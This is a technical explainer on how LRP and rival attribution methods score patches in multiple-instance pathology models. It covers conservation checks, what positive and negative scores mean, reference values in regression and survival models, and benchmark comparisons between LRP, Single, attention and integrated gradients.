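A user can find most losses by adding up the relevance at every layer and comparing the total with the explained logit. The total has to include the class token and anything else that is not a patch. It helps to start with ε = 0 and all biases set to zero. The sums should then agree up to rounding error, and if they don't, a rule or its code is wrong. With the biases restored, each gap should match the relevance of a known bias. For the three-instance bag with both the head's and the projection's bias, the sums would be:

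- −0.15 at the output
- +0.35 at the pooled embedding and at the embeddings h_k, after the head's bias has taken −0.5
- −0.65 at the encoder's output, after the projection's bias has taken 1

In a simpler check of their own, Ali and colleagues plotted the sum of the scores against the output. They attributed the small gaps that remained to biases that can't be assigned to any input. Plotting the two is safer than using a percentage error, which becomes meaningless when the output is near zero.

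In survival models, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues start from relevances at the outputs before the sigmoids. Those relevances do not sum to the risk score, so the instance scores should add up to the total starting relevance instead. With a single time interval, the risk score is sigm(y) − 1. An output of y = 2 gives a risk score of −0.12 but a starting relevance of +0.21. An output of y = 5 gives a higher risk score, −0.01, but a starting relevance of only 0.03. The size of the instance scores is therefore a poor guide to which of two patients is at greater risk.

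Instance scores can pass the check and still be wrong. Leaving the head's bias out of the denominator makes the scores add up exactly to the output of −0.15 but reverses every sign, while keeping the bias as a separate term appears to fail the check by 0.5. The check is therefore most useful for finding where relevance went, and users need other tests to judge whether the scores are right.

### Insensitivity to later layers

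A more general criticism of propagation methods is that their heatmaps may barely depend on the network's later layers. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested a range of these methods, including versions of LRP, and found that all but one gave explanations that were nearly independent of the later layers' parameters. This happens with rules that pass on only positive shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40 per cent to the other one. After three layers, relevances of 1 and 0 at the top become 0.504 and 0.496, while 0 and 1 become 0.496 and 0.504, so two opposite explanations end up almost identical.

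When shares can be negative, the difference between two scores can grow from layer to layer instead of fading. For example, if each unit passes 150 per cent of its relevance straight down and −50 per cent across, scores of 1 and 0 become 4.5 and −3.5 after three layers. LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon with a small ε use signed shares. The problem can't arise for instance scores in AttnMIL with a linear head, because r_k = a_k l_k contains the head's weight vector, so reversing that vector reverses every score. The criticism applies more to pixel-level heatmaps made by propagating relevance through a deep encoder with LRP-gamma, which approaches a positive-only rule as γ grows.

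In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a related test that replaces a network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes. A method whose heatmap stays the same can't be explaining what the model learned. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) replied that the test is a poor way to rank methods. Neurons with large activations tend to contribute strongly even when the layers above them are random, so a good explanation should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noisy heatmaps can do well on the test.

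In AttnMIL, replacing the head's weights with random numbers would change every logit l_k but none of the attention weights a_k. If a few patches hold most of the attention, they would probably still have the largest scores in absolute terms, although their signs could change. A test that compared only the brightness of the heatmaps from before and after would report a strong similarity, and it would be correct, because the randomised model still relies mostly on those patches. Randomising the attention network would also change the scores, even though the fixed-attention rule sends no relevance into it, because the forward pass would produce new attention weights a_k.

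## What does a positive or negative instance score mean?

Even when the scores add up to the output, the sum doesn't settle what any one of them means. Hense and colleagues approach this through an ideal that they call the evidence function, which xMIL-LRP is meant to estimate. It takes a bag, the bag's label and one instance, and returns a number for the impact of that instance on the label. They assume that it has three properties:

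- Context sensitivity: an instance's score may depend on the other instances in the bag.
- Sign: a positive score means a positive impact on the label, a negative score means a negative impact, and an instance with a score of zero is irrelevant.
- Ordering: of two positive scores, the higher one means the greater positive impact, and of two negative scores, the lower one means the greater negative impact.

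The definition depends on the term "impact" but leaves it unspecified, and Hense and colleagues concede that impact is hard to quantify. Many different functions therefore satisfy the definition. For example, squaring every score while keeping its sign turns 2, 1 and −3 into 4, 1 and −9, and the new scores have the same three properties.

Hense and colleagues had to choose an evidence function for their tests on bags of handwritten digits. In one task, the label depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither, and the function gives every 8 a score of +1 for the class "both". A bag of 30 digits usually contains several 8s, so removing one would rarely change the label. In this task, a positive score therefore means that the digit is the right kind of evidence for the class, but it is a poor guide to whether removing the digit would change the label.

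The evidence function concerns the true label, whereas LRP explains the model's output, so the two agree only to the extent that the model is correct. On a misclassified slide, a positive score marks an instance that supported the model's output, which may not be evidence for the true label.

### What happens when an instance is removed

Many readers of a heatmap will take a red patch to mean that the output would be lower without it. AttnMIL is simple enough to check this. Take a linear head with b = 0, so that y = Σ_j a_j l_j. Each attention score depends only on its own instance, so removing instance k leaves the other attention scores alone, and the softmax divides the remaining weights by 1 − a_k. The new output is

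y_without = (y − a_k l_k) / (1 − a_k)

and the change is

y − y_without = [a_k / (1 − a_k)] (l_k − y)

The factor in square brackets is always positive, so the sign under removal depends on whether the instance's logit is above or below y, the attention-weighted average of all the logits in the bag. The sign of the LRP score, a_k l_k, depends instead on whether the logit is above or below zero.

An instance can have a positive LRP score even though removing it raises the model's output. For example, if two instances each have an attention weight of 0.5 and their logits are 4 and 1, the output is 2.5 and the LRP scores are +2 and +0.5. Removing the second instance raises the output to 4, because the first instance then gets all the attention.

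This happens whenever an instance's logit lies between zero and the output. On a slide with a strongly positive output, many tumour patches can fall in that range. Three tumour patches with equal attention and logits of 5, 4 and 3 all have positive LRP scores, but the effects of removing them are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Unless all the logits in a bag are equal, at least one is below the average, so removal would always give some patches a negative score, even on a slide that is entirely tumour.

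If the patch kept its attention weight but had an embedding of zeros, the output would fall by exactly its LRP score, a_k l_k. This is a less natural change than removing the patch, and whether zeros are a neutral replacement is debatable. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that compute the same function, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Methods that use zero as their reference point, including LRP, gave different attributions for the two. Moving a bias from the head to the embeddings also changes the LRP scores, as the previous section showed, but it doesn't change the effect of removing a patch.

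For AttnMIL with a linear head, a positive score licenses these conclusions:

- The instance's logit is positive, so a bag holding only this instance would have a positive output (or, if the head has a bias, an output above b).
- The instance's own term raised the weighted sum.
- Removing every instance with a positive score would leave an average of logits that are zero or negative, so the output could not stay above zero (or above b).

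An instance's LRP score does not reliably predict how the output would change if only that instance were removed. Ranking instances by score can also misorder the effects of removing them. In the following bag, whose output is 2.5, removing the instance with the highest LRP score does not lower the output the most.

| Instance | Attention a_k | Logit l_k | LRP score | Effect of removal, y − y_without |
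|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3 | +1.20 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 8 | +0.80 | +0.61 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.50 | −1.50 |

In a large bag, 1 − a_k is close to 1, so the effect of removal is roughly r_k − a_k y. The score r_k therefore differs from the effect of removal by about a_k y, the instance's attention share of the output. This difference is small for any one patch, but so is the patch's score. Patch flipping, the usual faithfulness test, removes instances and so measures the effect of removal.

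### One logit, a difference of logits or a probability

The sign of an instance score also depends on which output LRP starts from. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues start from the logit of one class, but in a model with a softmax over several classes, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same vector v to the weight vector of every class adds v · z to every logit and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also changes the instance scores from a_k (w · h_k) to a_k (w · h_k + v · h_k), which can flip their signs.

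The three-instance bag from the earlier sections has attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model's first class has the weight vector (1, −1). If the model also has a second class with the weight vector (−1, 1), the first class has a probability of 67 per cent. Adding (0, 1) to both vectors changes the sign of an instance's score without changing either class's probability.

| Explained output | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Sum |
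|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the first class | +1.20 | −0.90 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| The same logit after adding (0, 1) to both weight vectors | +1.80 | +0.30 | +0.20 | +2.30 |
| Difference of the two logits, before or after | +2.40 | −1.80 | +0.10 | +0.70 |
| Probability of the first class, before or after | +0.53 | −0.40 | +0.02 | +0.16 |

The second instance counts against the class in one model and for it in the other, although the two models give the same probabilities for every possible bag.

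Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from this freedom that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used it to alter a trained image classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added it to every logit. This left the probabilities unchanged, but Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits now highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. Lerma and Lucas tested only Grad-CAM, but they note that the argument extends easily to LRP.

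Nobody is likely to sabotage a pathology model this way, so the size of the shared part after ordinary training matters more. With a linear head and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the classes' weight vectors always add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of those vectors, which keeps its random initial value. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, shrinks this sum. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tried settings with and without weight decay for their classifiers. What remains of the shared part is probably small compared with what the model learned, but it could still give patches with weak evidence the wrong sign.

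The part that the logits share may also carry information. Srinivas and Fleuret propose interpreting a logit as a measure of how typical an input is of a class, separate from how well the input can be told apart from other classes. Training an image classifier so that its logits better reflect how typical an input is improved its gradient explanations. On a slide, tissue that is common in two cancer subtypes might then raise both logits and appear red in both heatmaps without helping the model decide between the subtypes.

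Explaining the difference between two logits removes the ambiguity. For AttnMIL, this means replacing w with w_1 − w_2, which cancels any vector added to both. With three or more classes, the user has to choose which classes to compare, since a patch can be evidence for adenocarcinoma over squamous carcinoma but against both relative to healthy tissue. A model with a single sigmoid output avoids the ambiguity because its logit already represents the contrast between yes and no.

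Explaining probabilities also avoids this problem, but it distorts the scale of the scores. For two classes, applying gradient times input to the softmax gives the scores for the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability. The signs and ranking stay the same, but the scores shrink towards zero as the prediction becomes more confident. Hense and colleagues show two slides with predicted probabilities of 0.9048 and 0.9997. The factor is 0.086 for the first and 0.0003 for the second, so the same evidence in the logits would look nearly 300 times weaker on the second slide.

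How well a method performs can depend on whether it explains a logit or a probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM-type methods tend to do better on probabilities and methods that integrate gradients do better on logits, while the results of simpler gradient methods fluctuate. Comparisons between methods can mix the two. In Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues' classification experiments, for example, LRP explains a logit, but the Single method uses the softmax probability.

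### Contrastive Integrated Gradients

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tries to build the contrast between classes into the explanation. It extends integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from a baseline input to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. The resulting attributions sum to the difference in output between the two inputs. The new method changes both the baseline and the quantity explained.

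For a tumour slide, the baseline consists of patches from tumour-free slides. Vu and colleagues rejected a baseline of zeros, since a zero vector may have an unintended meaning in the embedding space, which is the same objection as the one to LRP's implicit zero. In place of a single logit they explain

D = Σ_c (y_c − y_c′)²

where y_c is the logit of class c for the slide and y_c′ the logit for the baseline. D is the squared distance between slide and baseline, measured across all the logits together.

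A squared distance is never negative, so the method can't distinguish a move towards the tumour class from an equally long move away from it. The squared distance D is 18 whether the logits for tumour and normal change by +3 and −3 or by −3 and +3. A negative attribution means only that a feature reduced the distance. Vu and colleagues then discard this sign by scoring each patch with the average absolute value of its features' attributions. Their heatmaps therefore show where the model's response is strong, but not whether it is towards or away from the tumour class.

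The ambiguity of the softmax also remains. Suppose a modified model adds 3 to both of the slide's logits and leaves the baseline's logits alone. The probabilities for the slide and the baseline stay the same, but the logit differences between them change from +3 and −3 to +6 and 0, and D doubles from 18 to 36.

Vu and colleagues evaluated their method by starting with patches from the opposite class and replacing them with patches from the slide, highest score first. They recorded how soon the model predicted the right class. On CAMELYON-16 tumour slides, their method scored 0.950 with the CLAM model, compared with 0.891 for integrated gradients. With a simpler attention model, the scores were 0.965 and 0.962. The gain was larger for squamous lung cancer with CLAM (0.603 compared with 0.396), but another gradient method, integrated decision gradients, scored higher on lung adenocarcinoma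 with the simpler model. The test is suited to finding patches that distinguish a tumour slide from a normal one. It doesn't measure whether a patch counted for or against the class, and the comparison didn't include LRP. The logit difference is a simpler way to get a signed heatmap.

### Reference values in regression

In a classifier with one output, a logit of zero is the boundary between yes and no. A regression model predicts a quantity, and zero may have no special significance for that quantity. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should therefore include a reference value in the question. For example, the user would ask "Why is this item valued at 1,200 dollars when the usual price is 1,000?" rather than just "Why is this item valued at 1,200 dollars?"

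They illustrate this with an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the higher bid sets the price. Compared with a price of zero, both bidders get credit, with Shapley values of 650 and 450. But if the seller would not have sold below 1,000, the gain is only 100, and the higher bidder gets all the credit for it.

For AttnMIL with a linear head, LRP can spread a reference value c by attention, just as it can the head's bias:

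y − c = Σ_k a_k (l_k + b − c)

Suppose a slide has two patches with equal attention. On their own, they would give predictions l_k + b of 60 and 30 for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), a DNA-repair defect with a clinical cutoff of 42. The slide's prediction is the average, 45.

| Reference value | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30 | +15 | 45 |
| 42, the clinical cutoff | +9 | −6 | 3 |
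| 45, the slide's own prediction | +7.5 | −7.5 | 0 |

The last row has the same signs as removal because removing a patch amounts to using the bag's own average as the reference. The second patch may be red or blue, depending entirely on which question we ask.

This shortcut fails for TransMIL and for heads with hidden layers, where the output is no longer an average of single-patch predictions. One of two general solutions from Letzgus and colleagues is to train a second network to reproduce the original model's output minus the reference value, on cases within a chosen range. They freeze the last layer's bias or penalise changes to it, so that training doesn't put the shift there. The second network can match the original's predictions for different reasons, in which case its heatmap doesn't explain the original model.

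Their other solution rewrites the last layers without training. It subtracts a reference activation from each neuron of the last hidden layer. They choose these reference activations so that together they produce the reference value and absorb the largest activations, which leaves the finer variation to be explained. Letzgus and colleagues could compute Shapley values on five small datasets, and there both solutions came much closer to the Shapley values than shifting or rescaling the original explanation did.

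Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues retrain their HRD model on measured scores rather than an older model's output, so its heatmap cannot misrepresent an older model. They describe no constraint on the bias. A positive score is supposed to mean that a patch moves the slide towards an HRD-positive result. Their other regression target is the expression of the gene AURKA. They left those values as measured, so the reference is zero, or no detectable expression. Red therefore means above the clinical cutoff on the HRD heatmaps, but above zero expression on the AURKA heatmaps.

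### The reference hazard in survival models

The survival models have an implicit reference value that the user doesn't choose. They produce an output u_i for each of four time intervals. The sigmoid of u_i is the hazard h_i, the probability of dying in that interval after surviving the earlier ones. The risk score is minus the sum of the probabilities S_i of surviving through each interval.

LRP starts from the gradient times input of these outputs. Working out the derivative gives

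R(u_i) = u_i · h_i · (S_i + S_{i+1} + … + S_4)

Every factor after u_i is positive, so the score has the same sign as u_i, which is zero when the hazard is 0.5. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues therefore interpret a positive score as evidence for a risk above this reference. Early intervals tend to count more because a high hazard in them also lowers all later survival probabilities.

A hazard of 0.5 in every interval is a high reference point. A patient at that level would have a 6 per cent chance of surviving all four intervals and a risk score of −0.94. The kidney cancer patient whose heatmap Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues show had an even higher risk score, −0.63. But a patient with hazards of 0.3, in a group where 0.2 is typical, has a 24 per cent chance of surviving all four intervals, against 41 per cent for the typical patient. A doctor would call this patient high-risk, yet all four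 outputs are negative, and so is the total relevance. The heatmap could therefore be mostly blue even though the patient is doing worse than average. If LRP keeps the head's bias separate, the reference for the patches is instead the hazards that the biases alone would produce.

### A slide wrongly predicted HPV-negative

Hense and colleagues give a worked example from head and neck cancer. They trained TransMIL to predict whether a tumour carried human papillomavirus (HPV), which affects prognosis. Only 43 of the 433 slides were HPV-positive. On one of these the model's score for HPV was close to 0, so it missed the infection. (The running text calls this a false positive, but the figure caption and the score both fit a false negative.)

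The LRP heatmap explains the HPV-positive class. It is red along the border of the tumour and blue inside it, in the lower half of the tissue. A pathologist found a higher density of lymphocytes at the border, immune cells that often but not always accompany HPV in these tumours. So the model had apparently detected a real sign of infection, but the evidence against HPV inside the tumour outweighed it.

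The tumour did carry the virus, so the blue region shows where the model went wrong. It doesn't show that such tissue is evidence against HPV in general. Hense and colleagues name a feature that could explain the red border but none that could explain the blue interior, so the heatmap shows where the misleading evidence is but not what it consists of.

Neither of the other two heatmaps separated the regions. Single gave every patch a score between 0.95 and 0.97, so the model would have confidently predicted HPV from any one patch alone. AttnMIL with a linear head could not then give the slide a low score, because the slide's logit is a weighted average of the single-patch logits and its probability would also have to lie between 0.95 and 0.97. The low score must come from the way TransMIL processes the patches together. It may also matter that the model had trained on bags of 2,048 patches,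 so a bag of one was unlike its training data. Hense and colleagues suspect that such bags are uninformative for this task, and they observed the same pattern on various other slides.

This limits what the signs can mean in a Transformer. In AttnMIL, a negative score implies that the patch alone would count against the class. Here the blue patches had negative scores even though each would have predicted HPV alone. Their scores describe how they contributed in the context of this slide, which the evidence function allows for, and a reader can't check that by looking at one patch at a time.

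### Colours and magnitudes

Red means support for the explained class, which can change from one figure to the next. Hense and colleagues explain the HPV-positive class in most of their HPV heatmaps. But for one HPV-negative slide that the model classified as positive, the caption gives HPV-negative as the explained class. In that heatmap, the tissue that made the model predict HPV is blue, whereas it would be red in the others.

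Before colouring a slide, Hense and colleagues clip its scores at the whiskers of a boxplot, which extend 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles. They then use a colour scale centred on zero, which preserves the signs. If the middle half of the scores lies between −0.1 and +0.1, the whiskers reach −0.4 and +0.4, and a patch with a score of 20 has the same colour as one with 0.4. Clipping makes faint regions visible but hides how unequal the scores are. The area of each colour is therefore a poor guide to the balance of evidence, because a small area of saturated red could outweigh a large area of blue. Printing the total positive and total negative relevance beside the heatmap would show the balance.

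Attention and Single heatmaps usually have no zero point on which to centre the colour scale, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues colour them only in shades of red. They make an exception for Single in the HRD model, where a score of zero corresponds to the cutoff of 42.

Each slide has its own clipping limits, so equal colours on two slides can stand for very different scores. Raw scores are also hard to compare between slides, because they shrink as the bag grows. The slides used by Hense and colleagues had 10,454 patches on average, with a standard deviation of 6,236. A slide one standard deviation above the mean has about four times as many patches as a slide one below it, so its average attention weight is about a quarter as large, and so is the score of a typical patch with the same logit. Multiplying each score by the number of patches in the bag would correct for bag size in AttnMIL,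 but not for differences in how the attention is distributed.

Even within one slide, a score of 2 may not mean twice the influence of a score of 1, because the evidence function requires only the right sign and order. In regression, the scores carry the unit of the prediction, but Letzgus and colleagues warn that any method's scores can be rescaled to add up to the output, even if the individual scores don't reflect true contributions. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the size of a patch's score matches its influence in units such as HRD points or survival risk.

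## How well do the scores do in tests?

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to test whether LRP scores are better than simpler alternatives. They either build artificial bags in which they know the role of every instance, or remove instances from real bags and record how the model's output changes.

### The rival methods and their cost

Of the alternatives to LRP, attention needs the least extra computation because the model already computes it when making a prediction. AttnMIL and MambaMIL produce one attention weight per instance. For TransMIL, the comparisons below use attention rollout.

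Several other rivals come from Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*. They exploit the fact that a multiple-instance model accepts bags of any size, so a user can change a bag's contents without retraining the model or inventing replacement data. With F for the model's output for one class, two of their methods are

Single: r_k = F(instance k alone)

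One-removed: r_k = F(whole bag) − F(bag without instance k)

Single scores each instance without the rest of the bag, and its scores can't be negative when the model's output F is a probability. One-removed gives signed scores, but it can give an important instance a low score if the bag contains similar ones. A third method averages the two scores.

Their most elaborate method, MILLI, is meant for instances that interact. It draws many random subsets of the bag, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model that predicts that output from the instances present. Each instance's coefficient is its score. To choose the subsets, MILLI first ranks the instances with Single, then includes high-ranked or low-ranked ones more often, depending on its settings. This wastes fewer samples on subsets that differ only in irrelevant instances.

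Integrated gradients usually starts from a baseline of zero embeddings. It avoids the conservation failure of plain gradient times input, but it doesn't hold attention constant. For the three-instance bag from the earlier sections, with the linear attention network that produced its weights, integrated gradients gives 5.20, −5.18 and 0.33. Both these scores and the fixed-attention scores of 1.20, −0.90 and 0.05 add up to 0.35, but the first two integrated gradients scores are several times larger in magnitude because they include the instances' effects on attention.

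The methods need vastly different amounts of computation for a bag of 10,000 instances. The figures in the table are based on 50 steps for integrated gradients and 10,000 subsets of half the bag each for MILLI, since fitting a linear model with 10,000 coefficients takes about that many subsets.

| Method | Extra runs of the model | Instances processed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | none | 0 |
| LRP | 1 backward | 10,000 |
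| Integrated gradients | 50 forward and backward | 500,000 |
| Single | 10,000 forward | 10,000 |
| One-removed | 10,000 forward | 100 million |
| MILLI | 20,000 forward | 50 million |

Single is much cheaper than its 10,000 runs suggest, because each run handles only one patch. MILLI also has to fit the linear model, and by the formula that Early and colleagues give, this takes on the order of a trillion operations per class. Hense and colleagues considered Single the only feasible perturbation method for bags of up to 24,000 patches, so their comparisons leave out one-removed and MILLI. (For AttnMIL with a linear head, one-removed would have been nearly free, since the removal formula in the previous section needs only the attention weights and logits.)

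How much those omissions matter depends on the task. Early and colleagues compared the methods on an attention model, using a ranking measure where a perfect score is 1. On bags of handwritten digits, where the label depends on combinations of digits, MILLI scored 0.92, one-removed 0.81, Single 0.78 and attention 0.75. On images of colon tissue, where each patch counts independently, Single scored 0.85, MILLI 0.81, one-removed 0.70 and attention 0.69. About a quarter of the instances in the tissue bags were key, so removing one changed little. The digit results suggest that a slow method like MILLI can beat Single when instances interact, but nobody has been able to run MILLI on whole slides at that quality.

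### Digit bags with known answers

Hense and colleagues tested LRP on bags of 30 digit images. For each bag, they kept each of the ten digits with a probability of one half and then drew 30 images of the digits they had kept. There were three tasks:

- 4-Bags, which Early and colleagues had introduced, has separate classes for bags with an 8, with a 9, with both and with neither.
- In Pos-Neg, a bag is positive if it contains more different digits from the set 4, 6, 8 than from the set 5, 7, 9.
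- In Adjacent Pairs, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4.

Each digit has a known evidence score for each class: +1 if it supports the class, −1 if it refutes it and 0 if it is irrelevant. In Adjacent Pairs, the score depends on the rest of the bag, since a 4 is evidence for the positive class only if the bag also contains a 3.

The tests use AUPRC-2, which measures how well a method ranks supporting instances at the top and refuting instances at the bottom. It is the average of two areas under precision-recall curves. The first is for finding the supporting instances, and it equals 1 if they all have the highest scores. The second is for finding the refuting instances after reversing the signs of the scores. (The printed formula selects the supporting instances with a minimum where it needs a maximum, presumably a misprint.) A random ranking gets 0.31,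 0.42 or 0.54 depending on the task, so AUPRC-2 values are comparable only within a column.

| Method | 4-Bags, AttnMIL | 4-Bags, TransMIL | Pos-Neg, AttnMIL | Pos-Neg, TransMIL | Adjacent Pairs, AttnMIL | Adjacent Pairs, TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
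| Single | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The scores are means over 30 trained models. LRP scored highest in every column except Pos-Neg with AttnMIL, where it scored 0.91 and integrated gradients scored 0.93. LRP's lead over Single is 0.01 to 0.05, which is often within the variation between training runs. Its lead over gradient times input on TransMIL is far larger, as one would expect, because gradient times input doesn't conserve relevance through that model's attention and normalisation layers.

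Single does well on Pos-Neg because a digit there plays the same role in every bag. Its weakness is easiest to see in 4-Bags. A bag holding only an 8 belongs to the class "8 without 9", so a good model should give it almost no probability for the class "both". Single then scores the 8 close to zero for "both", although the 8 is half of the evidence for that class. In Adjacent Pairs, a single digit cannot form a pair, so every bag used by Single is negative, and the ranking depends on small differences between low probabilities. Single still reaches 0.73 and 0.77, which is a little surprising.

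Additive MIL, which builds signed instance scores into the model, did worse than LRP on AttnMIL in every task, scoring 0.79, 0.68 and 0.71. It also predicted the bag labels less well. On Adjacent Pairs, its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for AttnMIL and 0.92 for TransMIL. These results are linked because the test compares the instance scores with the true evidence, so even a faithful explanation gets a low result if the model has learned the task badly.

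Chraki and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with their own code and got similar scores for the competing methods. Single scored 87.7 per cent on 4-Bags and 78.5 per cent on Adjacent Pairs, where attention scored 61.5 per cent. On 4-Bags, attention scored 86.8 per cent for supporting instances. Its average of 53.1 per cent therefore implies a score of only about 19 per cent for refuting instances, worse than the 32 per cent or so for a random ranking. Attention is high for both kinds of evidence, so reversing its ranking puts the refuting instances last.

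Chraki and colleagues didn't run LRP, but their own model's pair of attention maps scored 84.6 per cent on Adjacent Pairs, higher than any score in the table for that task. However, that model had also learned the task better than their AttnMIL had (an AUC of 94.1 per cent against 85.7), so the score doesn't show that its maps would beat LRP on the same model.

Pathologists have outlined the tumours in CAMELYON16, so scores can be checked against known answers on real tissue. Chraki and colleagues found that attention in AttnMIL, a simple model, identified tumour patches with an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.2 per cent. Attention in TransMIL, a Transformer, reached only 28.2 per cent, although TransMIL classified the slides almost perfectly and better than AttnMIL did.

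### Removing patches from slides

Most slide tasks have no labels for individual patches, so patch flipping tests whether the scores are faithful to the model. It ranks a slide's patches by score, removes them one per cent at a time, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly.

Hense and colleagues (2024) did this for four classification tasks: detecting tumours on CAMELYON16, distinguishing two types of lung cancer, predicting HPV infection, and predicting TP53 gene mutations. They summarised each curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average probability of the target class during the removal, so a smaller area is better.

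| Model and task | LRP | Single | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnMIL, tumour | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| AttnMIL, lung cancer type | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| AttnMIL, HPV | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| AttnMIL, TP53 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| TransMIL, tumour | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| TransMIL, lung cancer type | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
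| TransMIL, HPV | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TransMIL, TP53 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

LRP had the lowest (best) area in all eight settings. The most striking result was for TP53 with TransMIL, where LRP scored 0.24 and attention, the next best method, scored 0.64. For the same task with AttnMIL, LRP led Single by only 0.03. Integrated gradients did no better than a random order on three of the four TransMIL tasks.

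Hense and colleagues point out in their conference slides that LRP did best in 13 of the 14 settings, including the digit bags. They write in the paper's abstract that the method "consistently outperforms previous explanation attempts".

The patch-flipping test used only correctly classified slides. It didn't need this restriction, because it compares the scores with the model's output and never uses the true label. The AUC for TP53 was 0.75, so the restriction must have excluded quite a few slides, and users may most want an explanation when the prediction is wrong. The test also removed patches only from the top of the ranking, so it barely tests whether the patches at the bottom are really evidence against the class.

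### The 2026 benchmark

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues addressed both points in a much larger comparison, which appeared in the journal *Medical Image Analysis*. They used all test slides and removed patches in both directions. Their measure, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is the difference between two areas:

SRG = area when removing the lowest scores first − area when removing the highest scores first

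Higher is better. A faithful ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible in the first case and lowers it quickly in the second.

The benchmark has ten datasets: the four classification tasks from 2024, two regression tasks (the DNA-repair score HRD and the activity of the gene AURKA) and survival prediction for four cancer types. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested each dataset with every pairing of two newer encoders (UNI2 and Virchow2) and three models (AttnMIL, TransMIL and MambaMIL), which makes 60 settings. They ranked six explanation methods and a random order from 1 to 7 by SRG on every slide, then averaged the ranks.

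Single had the best overall mean rank, at 1.8, followed by LRP at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention, gradient times input and squared gradients were far behind, between 4.4 and 5.9, and were often hard to distinguish from the random order. This split into a strong and a weak group held for all three types of task, both encoders and nearly every individual setting. Almost all the pairwise differences that were not statistically significant were between methods in the same group.

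Within the strong group, the order depended mainly on the architecture. LRP was best for TransMIL, with moderate to strong differences from the other two. Single was best for AttnMIL and MambaMIL. The type of task also mattered. Single and LRP were about level in classification, but Single was ahead in regression and, by a smaller margin, in survival prediction. For example, Single had a mean rank of 1.5 and LRP 2.1 for HRD with AttnMIL and UNI2, while LRP had 1.4 and Single 2.3 for kidney cancer survival with TransMIL and Virchow2.

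The claim that LRP is consistently the most faithful method therefore no longer holds for every model type. It still holds for Transformers, where the evidence from 2024 was also strongest, but for AttnMIL, Single is at least as good. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues now recommend LRP for Transformer models and Single for the other two, especially in regression and survival prediction. They suggest integrated gradients where the other methods are too much work to implement, and advise testing several methods on each new application.

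The overall ranks of 1.8 and 2.1 are less informative than they look. Each architecture accounts for a third of the settings, and LRP would have ranked first in a benchmark with more Transformers. Ranks also don't reflect the size of a difference. If Single beats LRP slightly on nine slides and loses by a wide margin on the tenth, its mean rank is 1.1 against 1.9, even if LRP has the higher average SRG. In the HRD example, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call the difference in SRG negligible.

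It is hard to say exactly why the results changed between the two papers, because the encoders, the choice of slides and the measure all changed too. The improvement of integrated gradients on TransMIL, from no better than random to the strong group, is especially puzzling, and the 2026 paper does not explain it.

### Why Single may do well on AttnMIL

For AttnMIL with a linear head, a short calculation shows how the two methods differ. The output for a bag holding only instance k is l_k + b, so Single, attention and LRP rank the instances by

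- l_k for Single
- a_k for attention
- a_k l_k for LRP

so the LRP score is the product of the other two, apart from the bias. (If Single uses a probability from a single sigmoid output, the ranking is the same.)

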